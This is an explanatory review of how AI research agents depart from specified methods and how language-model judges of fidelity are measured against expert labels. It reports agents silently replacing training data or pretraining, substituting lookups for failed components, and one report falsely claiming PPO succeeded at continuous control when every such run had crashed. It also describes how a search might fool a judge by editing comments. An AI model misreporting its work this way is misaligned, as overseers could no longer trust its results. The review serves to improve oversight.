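In the first audit, differences between implementations made up 33% of the variation for Bounded and 45% for Agentic, while reruns of the same code made up 6% and 4%. In the follow-up, the idea accounted for much more of the variation, probably partly because the cards had changed. The early cards let the agent alter every setting of the boosted trees. The later boosted-tree cards fixed the five main settings, and the four ideas for each task came from clearly different families. The language model had changed too. An ICC therefore describes a particular set of cards and a particular agent, and a vaguer specification will probably lower it.

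In the follow-up, reimplementing an idea still changed the results more than rerunning the same code with a different seed. The standard deviation between faithful implementations of one idea was about 1.2 accuracy points for Bounded and 1.0 for Agentic, compared with about 0.5 between seeds.

### Does the lottery change the winner?

One card in the first audit specified products of pairs of input variables as extra inputs. Three programs implemented it, and the judging model rated all three faithful. The unmodified baseline classified 216 of 231 test items correctly, and the three programs got 221, 217 and 212. The programs differed in how they built and scaled the products and, in one case, in the learning rate and regularisation, all of which the card allowed. A rival idea got 217, so an agent would prefer the products if it saw only the first program but the rival if it saw only the third.

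To measure how often this happens, Ning and colleagues picked a winning idea using one program per idea, then checked it against the average of each idea's other two programs. The winner changed in 10 of 39 decisions (26%) for Bounded and 17 of 39 (44%) for Agentic. Some of those changes came from the rule for breaking ties. A later recount covered every combination of programs and counted a change only when the two sets of top-scoring ideas had nothing in common. The rates fell to 14% for Bounded and 33% for Agentic.

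The follow-up tested whether more implementations lead to better choices. For Bounded, choosing an idea by the average of five programs did no better than choosing by one. Either way, the chosen idea was on average 0.49 accuracy points behind the best. For Agentic, this gap fell from 0.41 to 0.27 points, but none of the four planned comparisons was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple testing. So the lottery exists, but the evidence that it leads to worse choices is weak on these tasks. Implementations can vary a lot without affecting the choice if the best idea is far enough ahead.

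The evidence is stronger that a winning program's score overstates how good its idea is. If the search picks an idea by the average score of five programs and keeps the best of the five, the kept program beats the baseline by 0.48 points for Bounded and 0.80 for Agentic. Fresh implementations of the same idea did worse than the kept program by 0.38 and 0.45 points, so more than half of the gain came from that program rather than the idea. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The kept program is still worth using, but fresh implementations are needed to measure how much its idea improves accuracy.

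The variance estimates also suggest how to spend a fixed budget. With J programs and K runs of each, the variance of an idea's average score is

$$\frac{1}{J}\left(\sigma_M^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}\right).$$

For Bounded, the estimates are 1.37 for σ_M² and 0.21 for σ_R². Writing and judging a program took about 35 seconds, and each run took about 14 seconds. Twelve programs with three runs each take about 920 seconds and give a variance of 0.120. In the same time, the agent could write 18 programs and run each once, for a variance of 0.088. A second run per program would be worthwhile only if writing and judging a program took at least 13 times as long as running it.

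### How failed and unfaithful attempts count

Ning and colleagues use an intention-to-treat rule, which comes from clinical trials. A trial that follows this rule counts patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the drug. Here, every assignment counts towards its idea, even if the agent failed to implement it. The score is the relative gain in accuracy over the baseline, with these penalties:

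- A program that crashes, runs out of time or is not a valid implementation scores −0.10, as if it had cut accuracy by 10%.
- A program that drifts from the card, or has no fidelity label, is penalised by 0.02.
- A faithful or partly faithful program has no penalty.

The rule prevents results from being inflated by counting only the successful attempts. It measures how well an idea performs when a particular agent implements it, rather than how good the idea would be if implemented properly. This is useful for deciding what that agent should try next.

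The penalty for drift is also small. If it is subtracted from the measured gain, as the wording suggests, a card whose unfaithful program raises accuracy by 5% still scores 0.03, more than a card whose faithful program raises it by 2%. Partly faithful programs receive no penalty. The team repeated the analysis with other penalties, and the comparison between one program and five remained inconclusive.

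Some failures had little to do with the ideas. In the follow-up, 55 programs ran out of time in their main evaluation, all on the same task. When the team later re-evaluated all the programs for that task with fewer of them sharing the computer, 109 finished instead of 80. Under the main rule, the original timeouts still counted against the ideas.

The fidelity labels are the weakest part of the design. In the second cohort and the follow-up, DeepSeek Flash judged each program twice, under two prompts, and gave the same label for about 98.5% of the 2,736 programs. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a model that overlooks a substitution under one prompt may well overlook it under another. The same model had also written the cards and the code. It correctly labelled all 480 of the team's constructed test cases, but these were easy because half paired a card with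 code written for a different card and the other half left the code unchanged. A program that keeps most of a method but replaces one part is much harder to detect.

A program correctly labelled as faithful can still be an unfair test of the method. On a gesture-recognition task, one card asked for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. Two of its programs reached 56% accuracy and a third reached 17%. The judge marked the third as faithful, and the card did allow its limit of 300 iterations. But the fitting stopped at that limit before converging, so the score is very weak evidence about the method.

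### How ABE-Ralph uses the reference paper

Yu and colleagues start from a published paper instead of an idea card. ABE-Ralph works from a contract, a structured text file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods, expected results and computing limits. The published example is for DPR, a neural method for finding passages that answer a question. Under this contract, DPR must beat BM25, an older keyword method, and should place the right passage among the top 20 results about 78% of the time. GPT-4.1 generated the contract, so if it misread the paper, the error could carry through the whole audit.

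An agent then works through eight main steps. It looks for the real dataset, finds existing code to copy, plans the program, tries it on a few examples, runs the full experiment and writes a report. The contract also limits how the agent may fix problems. For example, if the program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 to 64 pixels across.

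The main text describes three checks on the result. The numerical check compares the method's result m_t and the baseline's result m_b with the paper's values, marked with a star:

$$\mathrm{sign}(m_t-m_b)=\mathrm{sign}(m_t^*-m_b^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|m_t-m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|}\le\epsilon.$$

With a tolerance ε of 5%, a DPR result of 0.75 is close enough to 0.78. The result passes if BM25 scores 0.60 but fails if BM25 scores 0.76, because DPR's advantage over BM25 has reversed. The second check is a semantic review for shortcuts such as hard-coded answers. The third compares the code's structure with the reference method and looks for the method's required parts.

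The pseudocode in the appendix is much weaker than this description. If it matches the real program, ABE-Ralph's own code does not follow its described design. The numerical check only looks for the expected dataset and method names in the results file, and its outcome does not affect the final decision. The semantic reviewer is Claude, which receives the paper's claims and the agent's report, but not the code. The structural check searches the main file for the required parts listed in the contract, but the printed DPR contract has no such list, so there would be nothing to search for.

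### What the agents changed

Yu and colleagues report that 13 of the 30 runs were clean and 17 had at least one problem. A run can appear in several rows of this table.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | DDIM, an image generator, finished 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Silent change to data or training | 6 | PEGASUS, a text summariser, trained from scratch on 50,000 examples |
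| Core method missing or not properly tested | 5 | BERT, a language model, was tested on tasks the agent had chosen itself |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | Vision Transformer, an image classifier, lost to older networks |
| Results saved under an unexpected name | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

Five of the 17 runs had only minor problems, such as missing results or misnamed output. The other 12, or 40% of all runs, had a more serious problem with the method, the training or the conclusion. The clearest misreport involved PPO, an algorithm for learning by trial and error. All nine runs on continuous control tasks crashed, but the report claimed success at continuous control based on CartPole, a simple game with discrete actions.

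PEGASUS is the best example of a silent reduction. Its main idea is a special kind of pretraining, but the pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained a model from random weights instead. That model performed 32% worse than BERT and 55% worse than BART, another language model. The comparison doesn't measure the value of the pretraining, because the tested model never had it.

The abstract also says that agents replace failed learned components with lookups or "oracle" functions that already hold the answer, but the paper gives little evidence for this. The main text gives one example, RAG, a system that retrieves documents and then generates an answer from them. It says the generator failed to compile, so the agent substituted exact-match text lookups. The appendix instead describes a working generator that answered from memory whenever retrieval failed. These are different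 faults, though either would spoil the test. The appendix describes no case of an oracle function.

Testing at too small a scale is a different problem, because the code can still follow the design exactly. Vision Transformer depends on pretraining with a very large set of images. Without it, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and older networks did better. The contract may sometimes be part of the cause. The DPR contract specifies a reduced-scale reproduction that runs for at most 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. An agent could follow such a contract exactly and still be unable to show the paper's claimed advantage.

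Other audits have found similar departures. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports 95 mismatches between method and code across 25 papers. In 49 of them, part of the method was missing, incomplete or replaced by a trivial fallback. In others, the code used a different class of algorithm, such as simulated annealing where the paper claimed iterated local search. *Beyond the Text* (2026) includes a category for code that uses synthetic data or a small subset in place of the stated dataset. The invented inputs in three of ERA's programs also fit this category. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) describes agents that run only a few samples, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists implementation discrepancies and early termination among 45 failure patterns. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts a mismatch between the described method and the code as a fabrication.

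### Detection without an answer key

Yu and colleagues report no human check of the 17 flagged runs or the 13 clean ones, so readers can't tell how many departures ABE-Ralph missed or how many of its warnings were false. By contrast, *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) compared its automated auditor with human judges and found more than 80% agreement.

ABE-Ralph seems likely to give false warnings because it assigns labels by searching the verification results for fixed patterns of words. One pattern, "baseline" followed by "outperform", is meant to catch reversed conclusions, but it would also match "The baseline was outperformed by DPR", which is the expected result. Another pattern flags an agent that says it trained from scratch, but may miss one that did so without saying it.

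The team switched off each check in turn. The average score of 44.2 fell by 5.5 points without the semantic review, 1.6 without the structural check and 0.7 without the numerical check. This score combines the design, reliability, rigour and completeness of the experiments, so it does not measure the share of departures detected. The ablation also removed instructions from the agent's prompts, so part of the drop may reflect poorer guidance. The 17 problem runs apparently came from ABE-Ralph itself, so giving the agent a contract did not prevent them.

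The programs for both forecasting papers passed. According to the case notes, the Informer program contained the specified sparse attention and reproduced its efficiency gains, and the Autoformer program split the series into components as required and beat an ordinary transformer. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 40% of such runs had a serious problem, two runs would both be clean 36% of the time. The agent could also copy existing code, which is easier than building a model from a few sentences, as ERA had to. ABE-Ralph matched or beat the best known result on one of the six open-ended forecasting tasks, but those tasks had no reference method to follow.

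### A good idea rejected after one bad run

The PEGASUS failure could easily happen in a search for forecasting models. Suppose an agent's best model so far is Flusion's autoregression, with a mean WIS of 39.5. The next idea is Flusion's boosted trees, which scored 30.3 when trained on hospital data and two older surveillance systems. The older data fail to download, so the agent trains on the hospital data alone and doesn't mention the change. The program runs and scores 41.5, which is worse than 39.5, so the search rejects the idea, even though a program that followed the design would have cut the error by 23%.

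More attempts help if the failure is random. If each download has a 30% chance of failing, a search that makes one attempt wrongly rejects the idea 30% of the time. If it instead averages the scores of three independent attempts, it rejects the idea only when all three downloads fail, which happens 2.7% of the time. Even with two failures, the average of 37.8 still beats the autoregression.

But if the sandbox has no internet access, every attempt will fail in the same way. Three programs will score about 41.5, and their agreement will look like strong evidence against the idea. An intention-to-treat average won't correct this, because all three failures still count against the idea. The search needs a fidelity check before it records a result, and a separate label for ideas it has not yet tested. It could then fix the download and try again.

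## How a fidelity judge is measured against expert labels

A fidelity check can prevent such mistakes only if its verdicts are usually right. Researchers measure how reliable a language-model judge is by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who know the methods.

### Criteria and expert labels

The experts first need a written rule for what counts as a departure from the specified design. ERA's audit had no published rule, and the share of faithful programs falls from 90% to as little as 62% under stricter readings of its notes. The same judge's measured accuracy could therefore be high or low depending on which reading the experts used.

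Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, offer a good starting point. They tested whether language models can find mismatches between scientific papers and their code. A mismatch counts only if it changes the method's logic, experimental protocol or mathematics, and it can take three forms:

- A difference is code that does something other than what the text describes, such as boosted trees in place of an autoregression.
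- A code omission is a described step that the code lacks, such as a separate variance for each state.
- A paper omission is an important component that only the code contains, such as the "smoothing factor" in ERA's climate baseline.

The definition of a discrepancy excludes bugs, default settings that a user can change, and routine engineering. A program that doesn't cut off negative values before raising them to the fourth power therefore counts as having a bug rather than a discrepancy, and somebody has to look for such errors separately. A rule for forecasting programs should also cover invented input data, which ERA's inspectors let pass in three programs.

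At least two experts then label the same programs independently, without knowing the WIS or the judge's verdict. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), a test of agents that rebuild existing software, used a weaker design. Four experts reviewed its judge's assessments of 20 samples and considered more than 95% of them correct. An expert who sees a verdict of "complete" first may not look for a missing component that they would have found by reading the program independently.

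Disagreement between experts also limits what the comparison can show. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 66% to 96% agreement between judges and experts across 13 studies. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The experts should therefore report their rate of agreement from before they discussed the hard cases and settled on final labels. The judge's developers should write its prompt using programs outside the test set and leave it unchanged for the test.

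### Detection, false alarms and kappa

The detection rate is the share of real departures that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful programs that it flags. Many studies report only simple agreement, which combines the two and depends heavily on how common departures are.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = e_D\, j_D + e_F\, j_F.$$

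Here p_o is the observed agreement. The experts label a share e_D of the programs as departures and a share e_F as faithful, and j_D and j_F are the judge's corresponding shares. The sum p_e is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its verdicts at random in the proportions j_D and j_F. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

ERA's COVID-19 audit covers 51 programs, of which the inspectors marked five as full or partial departures. Here is how three imaginary judges would do on them:

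| Judge | Departures caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 46 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "faithful" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 3 | 92% | 0.62 |
| Suspicious | 5 | 10 | 80% | 0.41 |

The careful judge flags 7 programs and passes 44. Chance agreement is therefore (5/51)(7/51) + (46/51)(44/51) = 0.79, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.62. It agrees with the experts only two percentage points more often than the judge that catches nothing.

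A judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the unfaithful ones. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and two language models rated 130 readouts of a coding model's goals as faithful or not, and the people rejected eight. GPT-5 agreed with the people on 93.8% of the readouts but rejected only one of those eight, and its kappa was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96.2%, rejected six of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69.

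Kappa alone isn't enough to choose a judge, because it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does. A team with time to reread 15 flagged programs might prefer the suspicious judge, which misses nothing in this example. The detection and false-alarm rates belong in the report alongside kappa.

Five departures are also too few to measure a detection rate. If a judge catches four of them, the 95% interval is roughly 38% to 96% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, so the judge might miss most departures or almost none. Catching 40 out of 50 would narrow the interval to between 67% and 89%. But if one program in ten departs from its design, experts would have to label about 500 programs to find 50 departures.

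Planting departures in working code takes less work than collecting expert labels. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real departures from bug reports and reproduction studies, and had GPT-5 plant 543 more in research code. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted departures, while no model found more than 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 may have had an advantage on departures it had written itself. Still, models that did well on planted departures also did well on real ones, with a correlation of 0.94 across 22 models. Planted departures therefore seem useful for choosing between judges, but a judge may catch a smaller share of real ones.

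### Correcting the count

A judge with known error rates can help estimate how many programs in a large collection are unfaithful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. If the judge has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, and a share θ of programs depart, it should flag a share p = dθ + f(1 − θ). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the same relation for θ:

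$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{d - f}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs depart from the specification, and the judge detects 75% of departures and wrongly flags 20% of faithful programs. It flags 75 + 180 = 255 programs, about two and a half times the true number of departures. Correcting for these error rates gives (0.255 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.10, the true share.

The corrected share depends on accurate error rates. If an earlier expert sample had put the false-alarm rate at 15%, the corrected share would be 17.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the estimated and actual error rates matters most when d − f is small, and that it can distort comparisons between models if the judge's error rates differ between them. A judge calibrated on programs from one language model may need new labels for programs from another.

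### How a search exposes a judge's mistakes

The correction gives a share for the whole collection, but a search usually returns one program. In the same example, the judge passes 25 unfaithful programs and 720 faithful ones, so 3.4% of the accepted programs are unfaithful. If the search picked one of these 745 at random, it would have a 3.4% chance of returning an unfaithful program.

But a search picks the program with the best score, so it favours the 25 if substitutes tend to forecast better. The next table gives the chance that the winner is unfaithful, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score.

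| Average advantage of unfaithful programs | Without a judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.4% |
| Half a standard deviation | 34% | 13% |
| One standard deviation | 71% | 37% |

The judge helps in every row, but the risk is many times higher than 3.4% when substitutes have a moderate advantage. It could be higher still if the search reacts to the verdicts, as it may when the judge is inside the loop, like the one Martinson and colleagues tested. A language model that reads why the judge rejected its program might fix the code, or it might only change the comments and variable names that the judge relied on. False alarms are also a problem, because the judge has a one-in-five chance of rejecting the best faithful program.

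When specifications are difficult, more candidates depart from them, and a larger share of the accepted programs is unfaithful. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates depart, the same judge passes 225 unfaithful programs and only 80 faithful ones, so 74% of the accepted programs are unfaithful before the search compares any scores. All four of ERA's AI co-scientist ideas ended in departures, so a departure rate this high may be realistic for elaborate methods.

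The best measurements of this effect come from mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts recheck solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model had needed before the verifier accepted some solutions and rejected others:

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that experts found wrong | The better judge's estimate |
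|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% |

Problems that take more attempts are also harder, so the extra attempts alone may not explain the rise. A second language-model judge put the figure for the hardest group at only 12.6%. An audit of the verifier that relied on these judges would have missed at least half of its mistakes.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied the verifier's error rate. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and the verifier helped select one. With a perfect verifier, the selected answer was right 77.2% of the time. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, not far above the 20.9% achieved without selection. With a verifier that checked only the format of an answer, the figure was 21.3%. A fidelity judge that checks only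 whether the right method names appear in the code could help just as little.

### Tests on epidemic papers and time-series questions

Few studies have tested judges that check whether forecasting programs follow their specifications. The study closest in subject is *EpidemIQs*, in which Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that models epidemics on contact networks and writes papers on the results. GPT-4o scored the papers from 1 to 10. Five human reviewers (four doctoral students in network science and a faculty member) scored a small random sample using the same criteria, without knowing which system had produced each paper.

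| System | Judge's average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| EpidemIQs | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Single agent with o3 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Single agent with GPT-4.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The judge ranked the three systems in the same order as the experts did, but it overrated the weak papers much more than the good ones. With a pass mark of 7, all three systems would pass on the judge's average scores, but only EpidemIQs would pass on the experts' averages.

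The judge read only the papers, while the experts also inspected the code and outputs. The experts found that the single agents sometimes solved differential equations in place of the required random simulations, and in some cases claimed to have run the simulations. This substitution can change the conclusion. In a standard random model where each case infects two others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out about half the time, but the corresponding differential equations predict a large epidemic every time. If an agent misreports its method in the paper, no judge could reliably catch the substitution from the paper alone. The study therefore supports giving judges the code, but it doesn't measure how well they would read it.

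In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) had agents answer multiple-choice questions about time series, such as whether the period of a wave changes. A judge with access to the code filled in a questionnaire about each attempt, with items such as "wrong core strategy" and "implementation errors". To choose the judge, they tested five configurations on 36 examples that two of the authors had labelled by hand. Agreement with those labels ranged from 86.5% to 90.3%, and they used the configuration with the highest agreement.

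That figure is hard to interpret without a detection rate or kappa for the judge, because many of the listed errors were rare. When the chosen judge later rated all the agents that worked only through code, it answered "yes" to about 16% of the yes-or-no items, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with it on the other 84%. The two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.565, so the labels were uncertain. The judge was also chosen as the best of five configurations on the same 36 examples, which makes its score slightly too high.

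The judge had been told the correct answer to each question, which a fidelity judge wouldn't have. The study also validates a way of labelling reasoning errors, which an agent can make while following its instructions or avoid while using a method nobody asked for.

### Tests that compare papers with code

SciCoQA comes closer to a fidelity judge's job. The model receives a paper and its repository and lists the discrepancies between them. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies.

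The models' reports were usually right. Baumgärtner and Gurevych hand-checked reports that matched no known discrepancy and found that 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's were valid. They then combined all the confirmed discrepancies for 20 papers into a list of 129, of which GPT-5 had found 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41%. A discrepancy that one of these models reports therefore deserves attention, but a report of no discrepancies is weak evidence that the code is faithful.

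The models found code omissions most easily and paper omissions least easily. A step described in the paper gives the model something specific to look for in the code, whereas almost every line of code contains details that the paper leaves out. The difficulty of finding paper omissions is a problem for searches, because an unrequested addition can raise a program's score, as ComBat did in ERA's genomics task.

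The true detection rate may be even lower than the benchmark implies. After the manual filtering, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 checked each discrepancy against the paper and code, and people resolved their disagreements. Discrepancies that neither model could confirm apparently dropped out, and those may have been the subtlest. The real cases also come almost entirely from computer science. A forecasting specification is often only a few sentences long, so a judge would have less text to read but would have to decide more often whether an unmentioned choice is allowed.

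### A judge from another vendor

A model that judges its own code may overlook a substitution it made when writing it. Using a judge from a different company could reduce such mistakes, and comparing two judges costs much less than hiring experts.

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) studied how the format of a specification affects the resulting software. Six language models wrote a task-management program from the same design in five formats, with three attempts for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 90 programs, and GPT-5 rescored 30. Canedo describes the correlation between the two judges' scores as 0.47 to 0.60, but the detailed results include a lower value, 0.37, for compliance with the stated constraints, the measure closest to fidelity. GPT-5's scores on that measure were 1.27 points higher than Claude's.

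The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Correlation is also a weak test of agreement, since two judges would have a correlation of 1 even if one always scored two points higher. Even when the judges agree, both may have missed the same departure from the design.

Canedo found no sign that the judges were biased toward code from their own company's models, but the scores don't rule it out. GPT-5's overall scores were higher than Sonnet's by 0.67 points on code from Anthropic's models, 1.00 on OpenAI's and 1.08 on Google's. GPT-5's higher scores on all three could hide a small bias in Sonnet's scores toward Anthropic's code, where the gap was smallest. The smaller gap could also be chance, because there were only eight to ten programs from each company.

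SciCoQA shows that two model judges can agree closely without both being accurate. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used the language model GPT-OSS 20B to decide whether a reported discrepancy matched a known one, and compared its decisions with those of Qwen3 32B, a model from another developer. Agreement between the two was high, with a kappa of 0.84. But against human labels, GPT-OSS had an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 87.5%, and Qwen3 had only 70.0%.

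Asking the same judge several times helps even less. If a judge missed 25% of departures and its errors were independent, a majority vote of three calls would miss 16%. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated calls on the same candidate are not independent. A judge that mistakes a feature called `R_t` for a renewal equation will probably do so all three times.

### One criterion at a time

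A judge can also work through a list of specific requirements. For the pooled autoregression, it might check whether the code uses six lags, shares the coefficients across all states, and gives each state its own variance. The judge has to cite the relevant lines of code for each answer, which makes its verdict easier for an expert to check.

*Dude* (2026), a system by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), does this for papers and code. One set of agents extracts individual claims from the paper and looks for each in the code. Another picks out notable parts of the code and looks for them in the paper. Using GPT-5.4 on the real SciCoQA discrepancies, it compares with simpler designs as follows:

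| Design | Discrepancies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one overall reading | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent told to check in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents, without filtering | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

The unfiltered version found many more discrepancies but also raised more false alarms. Some false alarms concerned trivial parts of the code. Others arose when an agent read a vague claim as a specific one and then rejected code that implemented it differently. Dude reduces these errors by having its agents reread the paper to correct their interpretations, and by discarding details that don't matter to the paper's contribution. It used only 7% more tokens than the single agent, but it still missed almost one discrepancy in five. A language model scored the results.

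*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a larger difference between two judging methods on mathematical proofs. It set its thresholds on 100 valid proofs, aiming to reject no more than 5% of valid ones. When the judge voted 16 times on each whole proof, some valid proofs received 16 votes against them, so the threshold became unreachable and the method caught none of 58 invalid proofs. When the judge instead proposed specific errors and voted on each, it caught 45 of the 58 and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs.

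A list of criteria works only if it includes the right ones. If the list for a wastewater model required a wastewater input but did not require the data to be real, ERA's mock measurements would pass.

### Tests that run the program

Some requirements can become executable checks, which don't depend on how convincing the code looks. The renewal equation implies that doubling R_t doubles today's infections. For the earlier example, where infections of 100, 120 and 150 gave 150 new infections with R_t at 1.25, a test could be:

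```python
past = [100, 120, 150]
x = new_infections(R=1.25, past=past)
assert close(new_infections(R=2.5, past=past), 2 * x)   # required by the equation
assert close(x, 150)   # also assumes one particular generation interval
```

The first check is fair for any program described as using this equation. The second is fair only if the specification gives the 20%, 50% and 30% shares. If the specification leaves the generation interval open, the second check will reject faithful programs that use a different one.

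Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecGuardBench* that agents often write checks of the second kind. The researchers gave coding agents 291 requirements from real Python projects, each with the surrounding code and a reference program, and asked them to write executable checks and the situations in which to run them. They then applied the checks to the reference program, to a version that violated the requirement but passed the project's own tests, and to at least one alternative that satisfied the requirement.

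| Agent | Violations missed | False alarms | Correct on all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 18% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33% | 27% | 45% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 26% | 15% | 63% |

The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the requirement, often because they copied what the reference program happened to do. Zhong and colleagues tested this by showing the agents the violating version as the reference for 100 of the tasks. The share of tasks the agents got fully right fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though they had instructions to follow the written requirement. An agent that writes tests for its own forecasting program could similarly write tests that treat its substitution as correct.

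Language models created the violations and alternatives. Two authors reviewed 50 tasks by hand, agreed on 94.7% of their judgements, and confirmed the models' decisions on 98% of the tasks. SpecGuardBench is therefore reasonably good evidence of how well agents turn written requirements into tests, but its requirements concern general software. It is harder to write a test for whether a forecasting program "estimates R_t" than for whether a function raises the right error.

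Tests and judges can catch different problems. In Canedo's study, an automated checker searched the code for forbidden connections between components. It found none in 11 programs that Sonnet scored 5 or lower out of 10 for constraint compliance. Canedo attributes this to violations the checker couldn't detect, such as connections routed through another component. Sonnet also gave full marks to a program in which the checker had found a forbidden connection.

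### Fresh expert samples from the top of the search

Experts still need to read the programs that the search is about to select, because the search has already filtered them for both a good score and a favourable verdict from the judge.

A team could take the 20 best-scoring programs that the judge accepted and have two experts read them without seeing the scores or verdicts. If the experts find no departures from the specified design, the true departure rate among such programs could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 programs and no departures, the limit falls to about 5%. The programs should come from different branches or repeated searches, because 20 revisions of the same ancestor may all share one substitution and provide little more information than a single program.

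This sample can't be used to measure false alarms because it contains only accepted programs. The experts should also read some high-scoring programs that the judge rejected, since false alarms do the most harm there. If the developers then use the labels to improve the judge's prompt, they need new programs for the next test, because testing on the old ones would overstate the judge's accuracy.
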